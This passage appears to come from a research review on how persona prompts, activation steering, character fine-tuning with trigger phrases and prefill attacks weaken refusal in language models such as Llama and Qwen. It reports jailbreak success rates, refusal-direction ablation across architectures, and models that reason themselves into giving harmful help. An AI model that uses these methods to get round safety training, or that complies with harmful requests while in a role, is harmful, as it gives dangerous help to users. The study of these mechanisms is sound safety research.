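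| Condition in Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Added, and removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| Added, and removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Added, and removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Added, and removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
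| Added, and a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

Steering cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the replies were incoherent or only partly answered the request. The drop in refusals therefore greatly overstates how willing the model became to help.

The recovery to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it seems that persona controls whether a refusal reaches the output, though Zhong and Li treat it as their strongest. They added and removed the direction at the same layer, so the removal erased what the steering had added. In the two-number example, adding 3*v* to *h* and then removing everything along *v* gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as removing everything along *v* without adding anything first. Removal at layer 18 failed because it happened before the steering.

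The result at layer 22, two layers after the steering, is better evidence. Removing the compliant direction there restored most refusals, while removing a random one restored none, so the drop in refusals still depended on the compliant direction. Qwen2.5-7B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Steering lowered its refusal rate from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing the direction at layer 22 raised it to 75.7%. These results show that a compliant direction can suppress refusal in the later layers, but not that an ordinary refusal depends on the model's persona there.

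The compliant direction was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine of about 0.1 in both models, so a model could become more compliant without moving away from the assistant persona. Nor was the compliant direction simply the reverse of the refusal direction, since the cosine between them was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. A role may weaken refusals by moving the model away from the assistant persona or by making the assistant more obedient. Measuring only the Assistant Axis or only the compliant direction would miss one of these effects.

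### Prompts and steering have different effects

A persona prompt changes a model's input, while steering changes its activations directly. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using 25 personas based on standard personality traits. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

| Model | Persona in the system prompt | Persona added by steering |
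|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Steering was much more dangerous than prompting in Llama and much less dangerous in the other three models. In Llama, the same persona could even have opposite effects under the two methods. A conscientious and agreeable persona led to unsafe answers 3.8% of the time when prompted and 81.8% of the time when steered. Li and colleagues found this gap even after adjusting the steering so that both methods expressed the persona equally strongly in harmless conversations. Part of the reason may be that Llama's direction for conscientiousness points away from its direction for refusal, so steering towards conscientiousness would also weaken refusal.

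This is a serious problem for using Zhong and Li's result to explain role-play jailbreaks, because they produced compliance only by steering and saw the clearest effect in the same Llama model. It matters less for the Assistant Axis, since Lu and colleagues also measured the effects of persona prompts. Prompts gave much more consistent results across models. The personas that were most dangerous as prompts in one model tended to be the most dangerous in the others, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.96.

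Despite such differences, refusal may be similar across types of network. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared transformers, the usual design for chat models, with networks that carry information through a text in other ways. They found the refusal direction in one network, translated it into another's activation space and removed it there. The second network then answered harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, although the effect was weaker in one design. However, the researchers had to look for the direction in a different part of each network, so the means of disrupting refusal may differ between designs.

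### Meaning, wording and training

If a role works through the character it describes, different descriptions of the same character should have similar effects. Park, Kim and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). They kept the jailbreak fixed and changed only the personality described in the system prompt, writing ten paraphrases for each of five traits. The jailbreak succeeded most often with the "open" personality (46.8% on average) and least often with the "agreeable" one (18.4%). The five traits ranked in the same order as with the original descriptions, and the trait explained about 74% of the variation in success.

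The wording still mattered, because for every trait, the paraphrases had a higher average success rate than the original description, by 6 to 17 percentage points. These results come from one model and one automated attack, and Park and colleagues found that a trait's effect could change completely when either changed. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, a "conscientious" personality raised one attack's success from 2% to 58% but had little or no effect on two others. No personality made any of the seven models in the study answer a harmful request without a jailbreak. A persona's meaning thus seems to matter more than its exact wording, and even a harmless persona can change how well a jailbreak works.

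Park and colleagues also found a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Across only six conditions, each personality's average score along this direction had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack's success rate. The correlation fell to 0.61 when they applied the direction to ordinary role prompts that users had shared. They did not steer the model along this direction, so they do not claim that it causes the difference.

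What a model has learned about a character also affects its answers. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two open models on everyday advice written in an evil, sycophantic or fabricating voice. They then sent the models harmful requests framed to suit the character, without obvious role-play wording. The original models gave usable harmful help in 0% to 1% of cases, and the retrained models did so in 45% to 81%.

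In another version, training tied each character to a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, so a character can stay hidden until something in the prompt brings it out. This agrees with the persona selection model, though the internal evidence is again only correlational. The same framings almost never worked before the retraining, which also suggests that a subtle prompt cannot bring out every character a network could write. Lu and colleagues had far more success with unmodified models, but their prompts described harmful characters openly, and they counted any harmful reply, not just usable instructions.

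The sycophantic character is the closest to a model that complies for approval, as in Ackles and Whitson's theory. It gave harmful help in 56% of cases in one model and 45% in the other, compared with 76% and 81% for the evil character. Eagerness to please was therefore enough to produce harmful help in about half of cases, though less often than harmful aims did.

### The parts of a role-play prompt

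A role-play prompt usually contains more than a character. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided four such prompts into a persona, a fictional or professional scenario, and final instructions on the task, its rules and the answer's format. They tested every combination of these parts on four open models. Adding the scenario to the final instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the final instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

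This favours the theory of competing goals, which predicts that instructions about the task account for most of the effect. However, the persona was added last in that comparison, when compliance was already high and had less room to rise. The four prompts also presented the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical research. None of these needs an unscrupulous character, so the result may not apply to prompts built around one.

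Chowdhury and colleagues also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in the same form. They subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, with and without the role-play prompt. If the difference is *r* without role-play and *d* with it, the share of the original difference that survives is

(*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*),

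where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, take *r* = (3, 4), so that *r* · *r* = 25. If *d* is (1, 4), the share is (3 + 16) / 25 = 0.76. If *d* is (1, 0), it is 3 / 25 = 0.12.

The researchers measured this share at two points in the text. In cases where role-play had overcome a refusal, 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference remained where the model read the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 remained just before the answer began. The network still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as it read them, but little of that distinction remained at the point where it would have to affect the first words of the reply.

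Even when the model still refused despite the role-play, only 0.26 to 0.30 of the distinction remained at the later point, so this loss alone cannot determine whether the model refuses. In the Llama and Qwen models, the researchers also dropped a standard system message when they added the role-play, which could have affected the comparison. Gemma had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

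Altering the activations just before the answer changed how often models complied with harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads, small parts of a layer that gather information from elsewhere in the text, with the outputs from a prompt without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points on requests they had not used to choose the heads. But a broader form of steering against the scenario also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so it made the models more inclined to refuse in general rather than only restoring their response to harm.

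### Overriding a judgement or playing a part

Many of Milgram's participants objected and trembled but kept giving shocks, so something outweighed an objection they still felt. Something similar could happen in a model if its refusal signal remained active but something else outweighed it. A model could also comply without this conflict, because the character it was playing had no objection.

The measurements count against the idea that a role stops a model from recognizing harm, but they don't show that the model objects. A novelist can write a poisoner's dialogue knowing that poison kills, without having to suppress any objection. A network may likewise represent a request as harmful simply as part of representing what the text is about.

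Attacks without role-play can also stop a model from refusing requests that it still represents internally as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined an attack that supplies the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Under this attack, one small model went from refusing every harmful request to complying with 97 of 100, while its internal representation of harm stayed strong. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal separate most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposes that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

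Models that write out their reasoning sometimes come closer to overriding their own judgement. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless training in reasoning, recognise a request as harmful and then produce reasons to answer it anyway. This resembles a person talking himself into something, although no one has given the model a role. Written reasoning also does not always reflect what caused the answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, reasoning gave only partial protection against personas, and two reasoning models with persona prompts gave unsafe answers 17.9% and 15.2% of the time.

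Why a role changes a model's answers probably depends on the kind of role. When the role is an openly harmful character, the evidence suggests that the model is playing the part, because steering it back towards the assistant persona usually changed its advice without producing a refusal. In a professional scenario, the model may detect that the subject is harmful and still treat answering as appropriate work, like Orne and Holland's trusting participants. The third explanation, that a role makes a model act against an active objection, has the weakest evidence.

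Chowdhury and colleagues took measurements only up to the start of the model's answer, but Milgram's participants grew more distressed as the session went on. If a model is overriding an objection, its refusal signal should persist during the answer and strengthen as the content becomes more harmful, and slight steering towards refusal should make it stop partway through. If it is only playing a part, the signal should stay weak until a cue returns the model to its role as the assistant.
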